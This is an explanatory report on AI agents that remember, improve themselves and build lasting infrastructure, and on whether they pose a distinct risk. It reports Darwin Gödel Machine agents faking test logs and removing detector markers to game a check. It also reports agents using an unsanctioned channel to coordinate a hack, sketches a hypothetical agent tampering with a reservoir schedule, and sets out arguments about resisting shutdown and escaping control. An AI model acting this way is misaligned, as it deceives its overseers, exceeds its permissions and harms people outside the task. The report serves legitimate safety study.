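# AI systems that act on their own, improve themselves and build their own knowledge and infrastructure: are they a separate kind of risk?

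## What kind of AI system is meant

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking an action, reading the result and taking another. Companies use agents to write software, search the web, answer customers and run experiments. Some agents work for hours without instructions, check their own results, save what they learn, and build tools, files and channels that remain after the job ends. People who study AI disagree about whether such systems are a separate kind of risk or increase the risks AI already poses. The answer affects how to test them, how to stop them and what rules should apply.

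The worry goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines.

The systems now in dispute differ from other AI systems in how their parts fit together. They need not be ultraintelligent, or even especially clever.

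### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained network at the centre of an AI system. It takes in text or images and produces an output. GPT-5 is a model. ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and they stay the same when people use the model afterwards.

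A model by itself produces its output and stops. An agent is a model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and acts again. For example, if the export button on a website stops working, a model will give advice, while an agent will open the code, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try something else. The software that makes this possible is called the scaffold, or the "harness" by some developers. It consists of the prompts, the memory, the tools and the logic that decides when to call the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design with a log of everything that has happened, a loop that calls the model and routes its requests to the right tool, and a separate workspace where the model can run code and edit files.

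Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) put this into notation in their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. An agent at time t is a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold is Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ), where the terms stand for prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A separate working state, Xₜ, holds such things as intermediate plans and the recent exchange, and the system typically discards it when the task ends. The notation is useful because it separates what an agent consists of from what it is working with at a given moment.

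A run is the period from an agent's start to its termination or reset. During a run, the model can draw only on its weights and its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model receives when it produces output. The context is lost when the run ends. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers on the difficulty this creates for long jobs: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

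The usual remedy is external memory, which means notes, files or code stored outside the model that later runs can read. A text file headed "things that did not work" is enough. Infrastructure is a wider term for the lasting things an agent can use and build on, such as shared stores, communication channels, tools, accounts and computing power. It includes a shared folder, as well as the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI agents used to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers this incident.

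Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a customer-service agent whose developers rewarded short calls might start trying to get rid of callers. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting how the score is computed, without doing the intended task. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. The two overlap, but an agent can cheat on one badly made test without having a broader unintended aim, and it may be hard to tell from a single episode whether it has one.

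### Four properties

The agents in this report take a goal from a person and work out how to reach it without step-by-step instructions. They examine their own results and change course accordingly, keep what they learn, and build things that remain after a run ends.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a real case in which agents acted and checked their results throughout a research project. The company published the project in April 2026. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and repeated the process. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about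 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Such a project does not need any memory that outlasts it, so an agent working on a later problem could start from nothing.

Each of the four properties is old on its own. A thermostat acts without instruction, and a database keeps what people put into it. Some combinations are also old. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, generated, modified and tested its own problem-solving rules and kept the changes. But it could not reliably tell good changes from bad, and according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

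The combination therefore matters more than any one item on the list. An agent that keeps everything without examining it fills its memory with useless material. If it examines its work but saves nothing, the next run will repeat the mistakes it corrected. If it passes on notes but no tools or accounts, the next run has advice but no means of acting on it. With all four, each run starts where the last one ended, using what the agent chose to pass on. The system can then generate ideas, select the ones that work and build new ones on them, without human involvement between rounds.

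Systems can have these properties to different degrees, so the category has clear cases but no sharp boundary. A coding assistant that keeps a page of notes on its user's preferences has a little of each property, and people don't worry about it.

### One agent, three runs

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the difference, a laboratory has a program that forecasts river levels from rainfall. On three occasions, the laboratory gives an agent eight hours and a fixed amount of computing power to make the forecasts more accurate.

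Suppose first that the laboratory wipes everything between runs, including the agent's changes to the program. In the first run, the agent takes two hours to work out that three of the forty rain gauges report in inches and the others in millimetres. It then tries six ideas in the time left, and the best one cuts the forecasting error by a tenth. The second run starts with the same program, weights and instructions. The agent again takes two hours to work out the problem with the gauges, then tries six ideas, five of which it had already tried in the first run. Apart from luck, the agent can do no more in the third run, or the three hundredth, than it could in the first.

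Now suppose the laboratory keeps the agent's files between runs. Run one goes as before, except that the agent ends by saving a note about the gauges, a short script that converts the readings, and a list of the ideas that failed. In run two, the agent reads the note in a minute. With two hours left, it builds a tool that automatically tests variations on the program, and starts the tool on the laboratory's job queue, where it keeps running after run two ends. Run three starts with clean data, a working tool and the results of four hundred trials. The agent combines the two best variations and cuts the error by a third. Then it starts to investigate whether the forecasts go wrong in particular kinds of storm, which no earlier run had time to do.

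The weights are identical in all six runs, so someone who inspected only the model could not tell whether run three started from scratch or with four hundred results.

Mistakes accumulate too. Suppose run one also tried snowfall data, mixed up a column of dates, saw no benefit and wrote "snow data useless". Run three reads that note and never tries the snowfall data. And if the laboratory shuts run three down because something seems wrong, the job queue keeps running, because run two started it.

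Developers already build components of the second version. VentureBeat reports an arrangement in which one agent sets up the working environment, and a coding agent then makes some progress in each session and leaves artifacts for the next. Anthropic offers a tool that lets its model Claude write notes to files so that it can learn across sessions. The company has also described a process called "dreaming", which it says helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

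### Three things called self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. People use the term for at least three processes, each of which improves something different.

One is learning from experience, as in the river example. Ren and colleagues define it by an update rule, which in simplified form is Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁:ₜ, E). E is a signal from the agent's own activity, such as a test result or a critique of its last attempt, and U uses that signal and the agent's versions so far to produce the next version. The change has to be durable, so a conversation growing longer does not count, since it alters only the working state. The update can go into the weights, which is slow and expensive and affects everything the model does, or into the scaffold, which is quicker, easier to undo and more closely tied to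 one kind of work. When an agent stores an update in a form it can reuse, the survey calls it a skill. A skill can act on the world, like a routine for collecting wood in a game, or on the agent itself, like a procedure for writing new tools. Improving a skill of the second kind makes the agent better at improving itself.

In a second process, AI does the research that produces the next model. The successor improves, but the agents doing the work may be no better by the end. They also don't need lasting memory, since human researchers can carry the results forward. If each new version is better at making the next one, the process is recursive self-improvement, the modern version of Good's argument. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In the same piece, the company wrote "We are not there yet" about a system that could design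 and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

The remaining process is growth in numbers or resources, where an agent makes more copies of itself or acquires more computing power. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer for the news site Axios, describes the fear that self-improving systems able to copy themselves would compete, and that those best at acquiring computing power and money would have the advantage. Each copy is no cleverer than the original, but a thousand copies can try a thousand things at once, even if none of their weights or notes have improved.

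These processes can reinforce one another, but evidence for one is poor evidence for the others. For example, the share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't show what the company's agents remember from week to week, and an agent with an excellent memory may have no way to rent a server.

### Ordinary failures

Many problems with AI are simpler than this, and a claim that some systems pose a new kind of danger has to hold up when compared with those problems.

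Models give wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues print a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. The answer is a coffee bean, but a model that did not reason in steps answered "sugar cube" and explained, line by line, how well a sugar cube fitted. Such an error can do harm if a doctor or an engineer believes it. However, the error is confined to one answer, and a reader who spots it can discard that answer.

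AI systems can fail in the same ways as other software, and scale alone does not make a failure a new kind of failure. When Anthropic first built its service for running agents, it put the log, the loop and the workspace into a single container, a self-contained software package on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost, and engineers watching from outside could not tell whether the cause was a bug in the loop, a lost packet of data or a failed container. They fixed this by separating the parts. Anthropic also describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging flag, which Claude tracked down in about two hours.

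When someone misuses AI, the harmful aim comes from that person, as when a fraudster has a model write convincing fake bank messages. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests or can filter its output, and the police can look for the fraudster.

A single agent may also cheat on a single test. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times faster, while a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. An agent could cheat on such a test by working out which answers the checks expect, storing them and returning them without training anything. It would get a very high score without having made the training any faster. Once the developer notices and fixes the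 check, the agent starts its next run with no knowledge of the trick, unless it has saved a note where it will look during that run.

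## How agents learn from their own experience and build on it

An agent that saves notes can save a bad one as easily as a good one, so how much its later runs benefit depends on how it chooses what to keep. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes this kind of learning as a loop of three steps: generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them as a base for new ones. Evolution follows the same steps with genetic variations, and science with theories.

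Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. Open-ended learning is learning that continues like this, with no fixed end point and no new data from people.

According to Byrnes, selection can work in two ways. One uses outside evidence, such as an experiment, a test result or a lost game. The other uses internal discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, coherent and consistent with what one already knows. Evolution uses only outside evidence, so it needs an enormous amount of trial and error. Human mathematicians built most of their subject by discernment, long before software could check their proofs. Discernment can improve with practice.

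In a few fields, a computer can supply outside evidence that is never wrong. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had a built-in chess simulator that tested for checkmate, so it always had the correct result of each game. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. An AI system can search for proofs and train on those that Lean accepts, and it can continue as long as someone pays for the computing.

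Moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy, law and business have no such check. A sceptic could reply that people haven't made much progress in these fields either, so discernment may be worth less than Byrnes thinks. He finds this partly right but overstated. Scientists need discernment to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and some learn far more than others from each measurement.

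Byrnes judged that the models publicly available when he wrote did not have the whole loop to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake during a task, but it could record the correction only in its context. External memory gives an agent another place to record corrections, but it doesn't help the agent tell a correction from a new mistake.

### What a weak filter does

The reliability of what an agent stores depends heavily on how well it filters its ideas. Suppose that 30% of its ideas are sound, and that its filter passes 90% of the sound ideas and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the filter passes 270 of the 300 sound ones and 140 of the 700 unsound ones, so 66% of the 410 ideas the agent stores are sound. If the filter passes only 5% of the unsound ideas, 35 of them get through, and 89% of what the agent stores is sound.

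The gap widens when a result depends on several items. If a result needs five stored items and their errors are independent, all five will be sound about 12% of the time with the weaker filter, or (270/410)⁵, and about 54% of the time with the stricter one, or (270/305)⁵. In practice, errors often share a cause, such as one muddled column of dates. More results will then depend on five sound items, while the others will tend to have several bad ones.

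Stored items also shape the next batch of ideas. Suppose each new idea builds on one item from the latest batch. An idea built on an unsound item is also unsound, while one built on a sound item has the usual 30% chance of being sound, whichever filter the agent uses. With the weaker filter, the sound share of each new batch falls from 66% to 53% and then to 46%, and approaches a third. With the stricter filter, it falls from 89% to 87% and settles at about 86%.

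*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the fully general case, no automatic check that always finishes can guarantee that it will accept every real improvement an agent makes to itself and reject every false one. Adding randomness with a bounded error rate does not help. The result applies to checks that must handle programs of every kind, so it does not rule out reliable checks in narrow fields such as chess. A check can also avoid accepting any bad change by rejecting all changes.

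The quality of the check also seems to matter in practice. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) ranks checks from formal verifiers, such as Lean, down to a model's own assessment of its work. It finds that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked checks.

### Where an agent stores what it learns

Ren and colleagues split their update rule, U, into two cases, according to whether the signal from the agent's work, E, changes the weights, θ, or the scaffold, Σ:

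θₜ₊₁ = U(θ₁:ₜ, E), with Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ

Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σ₁:ₜ, E), with θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

Only the weights change in the top line, and only the scaffold changes in the bottom line. The subscript 1:t means the rule has access to every earlier version, so it can restore one if a change turns out badly. The agent can edit its scaffold directly, but to change its weights, it supplies material for a separate training procedure.

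Training data for the weights may be worked examples, the agent's judgements of its own answers, or records of what happened when it acted. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, describe STaR, a method in which a model attempts problems that come with answers but no working, then trains on whatever working led it to the right answer. When problems come without answers, developers may keep the answers on which repeated attempts agree. Ren and colleagues point out that this fails when a model is confidently wrong, because its attempts will keep agreeing on the wrong answer. A change to the weights lasts until someone retrains the model or restores an older version. Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also make it worse. One safeguard is to keep the original human data and add the new material to it.

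Memory usually holds text, such as an account of what the agent tried, a lesson or a plan. Often only the agent checks these notes, and they stay until something deletes or overwrites them. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) reports on 123 rounds in which AI agents tried to discover new skills for robots, and concludes that a corrupted memory is worse than none. To fix this, the researchers labelled every idea as tested and rejected, untestable, stopped by a technical fault, pending, or never run, and only a test that ended in rejection counted against an idea. Such labels would not have stopped the agent in the river example from ruling out the snowfall data, because it believed it had run a proper test.

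Even an accurate memory may not help an agent much. Philipp Schmid's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions PAST-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether stored experience improves an agent's later work. In many of the benchmark's scenarios, turning on the memory did not help.

Tools are easier to check than notes because an agent can run the code and see what happens, but a tool that runs without errors may still do the wrong thing. A tool keeps working as long as its file exists and the software it depends on stays the same. In Pi, an agent program that comes with only four tools, the agent can write an extension, reload it and start using the new tool without a person rewriting the core.

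The workflow is the scaffold's control logic, which also sets how often to retry and whether another model call reviews the result. A change to it affects every later task run through the scaffold until someone reverses it. The usual check on a change is a score on a set of tasks. Schmid describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing on revising the scaffold around Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The model then solved 79 of 89 tasks, up from 69, with better retries and better detection of when it was repeating itself without progress. Gains like this may shrink on unfamiliar tasks. HarnessOpt-Bench has agents revise a scaffold using one set of tasks, then tests the scaffold on a hidden set. Results across 111 runs varied sharply by model and task.

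### Voyager's library of skills

*Voyager* (2023) was an early system that combined all three steps of the loop. It is an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things out of them. The weights of its underlying model stay fixed, and it keeps what it learns in a library of small programs that each carry out a task in the game.

*VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends the system, describes how the original works. A curriculum agent chooses the next task based on the blocks nearby and the items the player is carrying. An action agent writes JavaScript code to carry out the task, and the game runs it. A critic agent then decides whether the task succeeded. If it failed, the action agent tries again using the critic's comments. If it succeeded, the system adds the program to the library, where later programs can use it. For example, a program for building a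 shelter might use one for collecting wood.

Voyager could use its library in a new Minecraft world to solve unfamiliar tasks, which other methods of the time struggled to do. It also did better than a version that followed a curriculum designed by experts, according to Liu and van der Schaar. Voyager's selection combines both of Byrnes's kinds of judgement. The game shows what the code did, and a language model judges whether that counts as success. But people designed the learning routine, and Voyager could not change it, however many skills it learned.

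### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. In practice, such proofs are out of reach for most changes to an AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment that tests whether the changed agent does better.

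Their system starts with a single coding agent with a fixed model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, software outside the agents picks a parent from an archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks, and goes on to a larger set if it does well enough. If it works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise, the system discards it.

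After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. That run took about two weeks. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models did not change, so the gains came from the scaffold. For example, the agents gave themselves a tool for replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

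Two comparisons suggest that both self-modification and the archive contributed. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made every later improvement harder. The archive let the system reach its best agent on SWE-bench despite two dips in performance along the way. The improvements also carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

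The agents also gamed the researchers' measures. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of a system it developed with university researchers, describes an agent that made up a log showing that its code had passed all the tests, though it had never run them. The log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent treated the code as tested.

The researchers tried to use the system to stop models from making up tool calls. They added special markers to the record of each real tool call so that they could detect when a model imitated such a record in its own text. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding made-up calls. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers that the detector looked for. It did this against its instructions and without solving the underlying problem.

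Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. A comment in the altered code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, so it is hard to tell whether the model meant to evade the detector. Selection by score rewards the change either way. The researchers found the change because the archive records every modification. They saw no harmful or malicious behaviour in their experiments, but warn that such a loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its benchmark leaves out safety.

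### Its successors

Several groups have built on the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, which an agent's own score predicts poorly. In Group-Evolving Agents, as described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), two parents pool records of their changes and the results. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) stores informative failures to guide the next modification. Like the original design, it keeps an archive of agents and scores them on a fixed set of tasks.

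Hyperagents were a bigger change. In the original system, agents followed a fixed, human-written routine for turning their test results into a plan for the next change. The design also relied on agents getting better at rewriting their own code as they got better at coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that getting better at writing poetry doesn't have this effect. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that modifies agents in one program, and it can edit both parts.

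One of the tasks was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The median score rose from 0 to 0.71, but the 0 means little because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. In a more informative experiment, the researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that modifies agents and let it produce new markers for 50 rounds. The best marker scored 0.63, while the original modifying part produced no improvement. Transferring the modifying part alone gave 0.62, so it accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

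The hyperagents had built some of what they needed for this themselves. They wrote a program to track performance across generations and created a memory for explanations and plans. In one entry, they recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but "too harsh", and suggested combining its critical reasoning with the better balance of generation 64.

This head start had mostly disappeared after 200 rounds in which the hyperagents could edit everything. Those with earlier experience scored 0.64 and those without it 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says it is unclear how such loops affect the efficiency of frontier AI research.

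### Who sets the standard

Liu and van der Schaar found that the self-improving agents of their time relied mainly on fixed loops that people had designed. They expected this to cause trouble because a loop that suits one kind of task may fail on another, and because an agent may outgrow its loop, for instance by getting better at producing answers than at judging them.

As of late 2026, this finding holds better for some parts of the loop than for others. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) distinguishes systems like Voyager, which cannot rewrite the process by which they improve, from newer ones like hyperagents, which can. But hyperagents cannot change how the system scores them, and in the main experiments they also could not change how it chose parent agents. The researchers kept these parts fixed for stability and safety.

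An agent can produce useful results under a fixed evaluator. Schmid cites autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes some training code, trains a small model for a few minutes and keeps the change only if the model's error falls. The agent could search freely because it had no control over this measure of success. About 700 experiments yielded about 20 changes that also worked in a larger setting, which cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

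A good reason to keep that control away from the agent is that the loop in the robot study also began to target errors in the evaluator. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* notes that a more capable agent finds these errors faster. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) therefore defines an independent evaluator as a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify.

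*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) partly lets the evaluator evolve too. The search runs in periods called epochs, and within each epoch one AI evaluator stays unchanged and grades the agents' work. Meanwhile, the system develops alternative evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as proofs that human experts have marked. If an alternative does better than the current evaluator, it takes over at the end of the epoch, and the system erases the scores that depended on the old one.

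On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent from this search solved 82.1% of tasks kept back for testing, while a comparable search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0%. Evolving the evaluator can also correct its faults. The AI reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. When the researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, they got one that accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time.

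The results on mathematical proofs are less clear. A panel of three AI graders gave the evolved proof writer an average of 4.33 out of 7 and a system designed by people 4.07. One of the graders came from the same evolutionary search as the proof writer, and without that grader the evolved system lost its lead, scoring 4.03 to the other system's 4.08. The standard error on the panel's averages was about 0.4, so neither difference is large enough to show which system was better.

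People therefore still set the standard in the Red Queen system, though indirectly. They choose the cases that decide which evaluator takes over, and the agents cannot edit the scoring software. Schmid writes that no public system strengthens its own verifier without also gaining the ability to game it. *Verify by Doing* (2026) appears to be an attempt to remove the remaining outside check, since its subtitle describes developing execution and evaluation together "without External Feedback".

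## The case that this is a different kind of danger

The checks that drive self-improvement, such as test scores, checkmates and accepted proofs, measure whether something works, not whether it was worth doing. Several researchers conclude from this that systems capable of open-ended learning are dangerous in a way that other AI systems are not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, each published a version of the argument in 2022. Yudkowsky's is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, and the other comes from Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*. Byrnes revised it in January 2025. "Alignment" is the opposite of misalignment, and an ability or a habit "generalises" if it carries over to situations unlike those in training. The argument has five steps:

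1. Open-ended learning gives a system knowledge, ideas and options that nobody had in mind when they trained and tested it. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, because the system's own discoveries and constructions have changed the situations it faces.
2. Reality corrects false beliefs and failing plans. In Yudkowsky's phrase, it "hits back" at wrong predictions. It does so in every field, so a system that learns from its errors can become competent in fields it never trained on.
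3. Reality does not correct bad aims in this way. A system can predict accurately, plan well and get what it is after, and nothing in its results will show that it is after the wrong thing.
4. Competence therefore carries over to the new situations, while good conduct may not. Yudkowsky and Soares put this as the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment.
5. The three-step loop keeps running, so each round can bring new situations in which good conduct may fail. This step is Byrnes's.

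Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which competence spreads and alignment fails. He states the fourth step more strongly than Byrnes does, because he expects alignment to fail unless someone solves the underlying technical problem.

### New options, same aim

For example, suppose training has left the agent in the hypothetical river laboratory with the aim of making forecasting errors small. Its testers saw it clean data and tune a program, and in those tests smaller errors always meant better forecasts. In run forty, the agent connects to a reservoir's scheduling system to find out when the operator will release water, and the connection also allows it to change the schedule. Because a river is easier to forecast when releases are steady, the agent can now reduce its errors by changing the schedule to make the river's flow steadier.

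If the agent does this badly, its errors grow and it revises the plan. When it does this well, the errors shrink, and its results leave out the farms that run short of water in August. Its aim is the same as in the first run, but no test covered the situation in which that aim does harm, because the agent had not yet created that situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a claim about how training forms aims, because a lack of correction would not by itself turn a good aim bad. Training rewards behaviour, and developers have no reliable way to write a chosen aim into a network. A system may therefore end up with an aim that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere.

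*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which this happened. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and rewarded it only when it got the coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. The agent was still good at the game, but it had learned the wrong goal, and nothing in training could have revealed this because reaching the end had always meant getting the coin.

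Soares adds that limits on a system become harder to maintain as it becomes more competent. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually do it better if it stays switched on, has plenty of resources and faces few restrictions. A rule that lets operators shut it down therefore gets in the way of almost any aim, and a more capable system is more likely to notice this. By contrast, many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so Soares compares competence to a well that systems slide into. Competent systems can still differ in what they use their competence for, which he calls a free parameter.

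He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI system in video games. The system learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to leave the Minecraft landscape reasonably intact. It also gives good answers to moral dilemmas, and the company decides that alignment was easy. Then the system becomes competent far beyond the games. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with any aim, but its training to accept shutdown stops working. Yudkowsky expects several safeguards to fail at about the same time in such a case, because one jump in ability can break the assumptions behind all of them.

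OpenMind is fictional, so it shows what Soares expects but is not evidence that he is right. For evidence, he and Yudkowsky turn to natural selection, the only process they know of that has produced general intelligence. It favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet their descendants invented contraception, which lets people have sex without reproducing.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor guide to AI. Evolution works on genomes over many generations, much as a researcher might search for better training code, whereas training an AI is more like one person learning over a lifetime. He therefore uses a designer instead of evolution in his comparison.

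In his story, a demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to be good at passing on their genes, but she can't make that an explicit goal in their minds, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of drives. Pain will keep them from injury, a taste for sugar will get them to eat, and an interest in new things will make them explore. She tests the design in Africa and adjusts it until people are about as good at passing on their genes as they can be. Then she leaves and comes back in 2025.

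The drives still work, but people now satisfy them by eating ice cream and exploring imaginary worlds at home. Some dislike the appetite or attention span Ev gave them and take drugs to change it. Many use birth control. Hardly anyone bids their life savings to become a sperm donor, as they might if they explicitly wanted to spread their genes.

Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and has sometimes returned to find them behaving oddly. The cause was usually an outside change, such as a shift in the climate, but occasionally a species had changed its own surroundings, for example by digging enough holes to alter the soil. Humans did this faster and more wildly than anything else she had made, while their brains stayed roughly the same. Byrnes is confident that another 100,000 years would surprise her even more, so he sees the change as ongoing rather than as a single step that people have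 already taken.

The story is meant to show that developers could design a system's drives and learning procedure in detail, test them carefully, and still fail to anticipate what the system would do after it had remade its circumstances. Whether the result would be bad is a separate question. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that humans have not died out and that most people still want children, so Ev might be fairly pleased. Byrnes replies that he claims only that Ev would be surprised, and that a reader can give a fictional character any wishes. If people replaced DNA with some other molecule, for example, she might be indifferent or horrified.

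That is much weaker than Soares's prediction. People also entrust the world to each new generation without knowing what it will do, and they are mostly content with that. Byrnes mentions a similar approach as a possible solution for AI, in which developers would give AI systems humanlike social and moral drives and accept whatever follows. He does not think current training produces such drives by default.

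### Rethinking methods and rethinking aims

In the river example, the agent's aim stays fixed while its options change. Soares has also argued that a system able to rethink its methods may rethink its aims. He discussed this at length with Holden Karnofsky. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023), which Soares reviewed, describes where they agreed and disagreed.

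They argued about a deliberately mild case. Developers take a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, train it to predict text, and then give it about ten rounds of further training to act exactly as a safety researcher, Alice, would. Both men agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe.

Soares expects the trouble to start when Alice reaches the limit of what anyone knows and her next step no longer follows a familiar pattern. She has to ask what she is trying to do and why, work out what is in her way, and put herself in a position to learn more. A model needs these habits too, or its work will resemble Alice's but lead nowhere. It will keep using them after training, and when it asks what it is trying to do, it may arrive at a new answer, just as people who think hard about something they value sometimes find that they value something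 else. Soares means that the system develops new concepts and starts to think in new ways, not that it rewrites its own code.

He also thinks that Alice's restraint is harder for a model to learn than her resourcefulness. Alice doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because it would be a bad way to get paperclips. So a model can predict her behaviour correctly while being wrong about her aims. A model that learns her resourcefulness imperfectly will detect its lack of progress and adjust, but nothing similar corrects imperfectly learned restraint. This applies the third step of the argument to what a model learns from people.

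Karnofsky found this plausible but much less likely than Soares did. He thought a realistic amount of training might teach a system to avoid obviously dangerous acts, and that a system could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not especially reflective. Soares was about 85% confident in his view. When Karnofsky asked why, Soares described imagining how such training might go and repeatedly finding ways for the system's conduct to diverge from what its trainers wanted. Other people can't easily check this kind of exercise, and Soares suspected his answer would be frustrating.

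Karnofsky and Soares discussed what might change their minds. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should reconsider if AI systems trained by roughly the methods of 2023 became the main contributors to good alignment papers without much sign of reflecting on their goals. Soares doubted they would agree on which papers were good enough. The Anthropic agents that worked on weak supervision in April 2026 are a partial test. Their success supports Karnofsky's view. But people had picked the problem and the measure, so the agents had little reason to ask what the research was for, which is the question Soares worries about.

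In the same exchange, Soares guessed that developers might let an AI system try out changes to its own code and keep the ones that worked. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this two years later. Its agents gamed their tests, but an agent can do that without developing a new aim.

Byrnes calls the reflection step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". He is undecided and says he would first want to know more about the system's design, especially how it came to have the whole three-step loop.

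### Bengio's argument about agency

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also thinks that some AI systems are dangerous in a way that others are not, but he distinguishes them by their agency. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues argue that an agent needs three things to be dangerous: intelligence, which is the ability to acquire and use knowledge; goal-directedness; and what they call affordances, meaning the things it can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but have no affordances.

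On this account, open-ended learning matters because it lets an agent increase two of the three by itself. Accumulated knowledge adds to its intelligence, and tools, accounts and computing power add to its affordances. More capability makes a loss of control more likely, because an agent needs skills such as hacking and deception to escape. It also makes the consequences worse, because the agent can do more once it has escaped.

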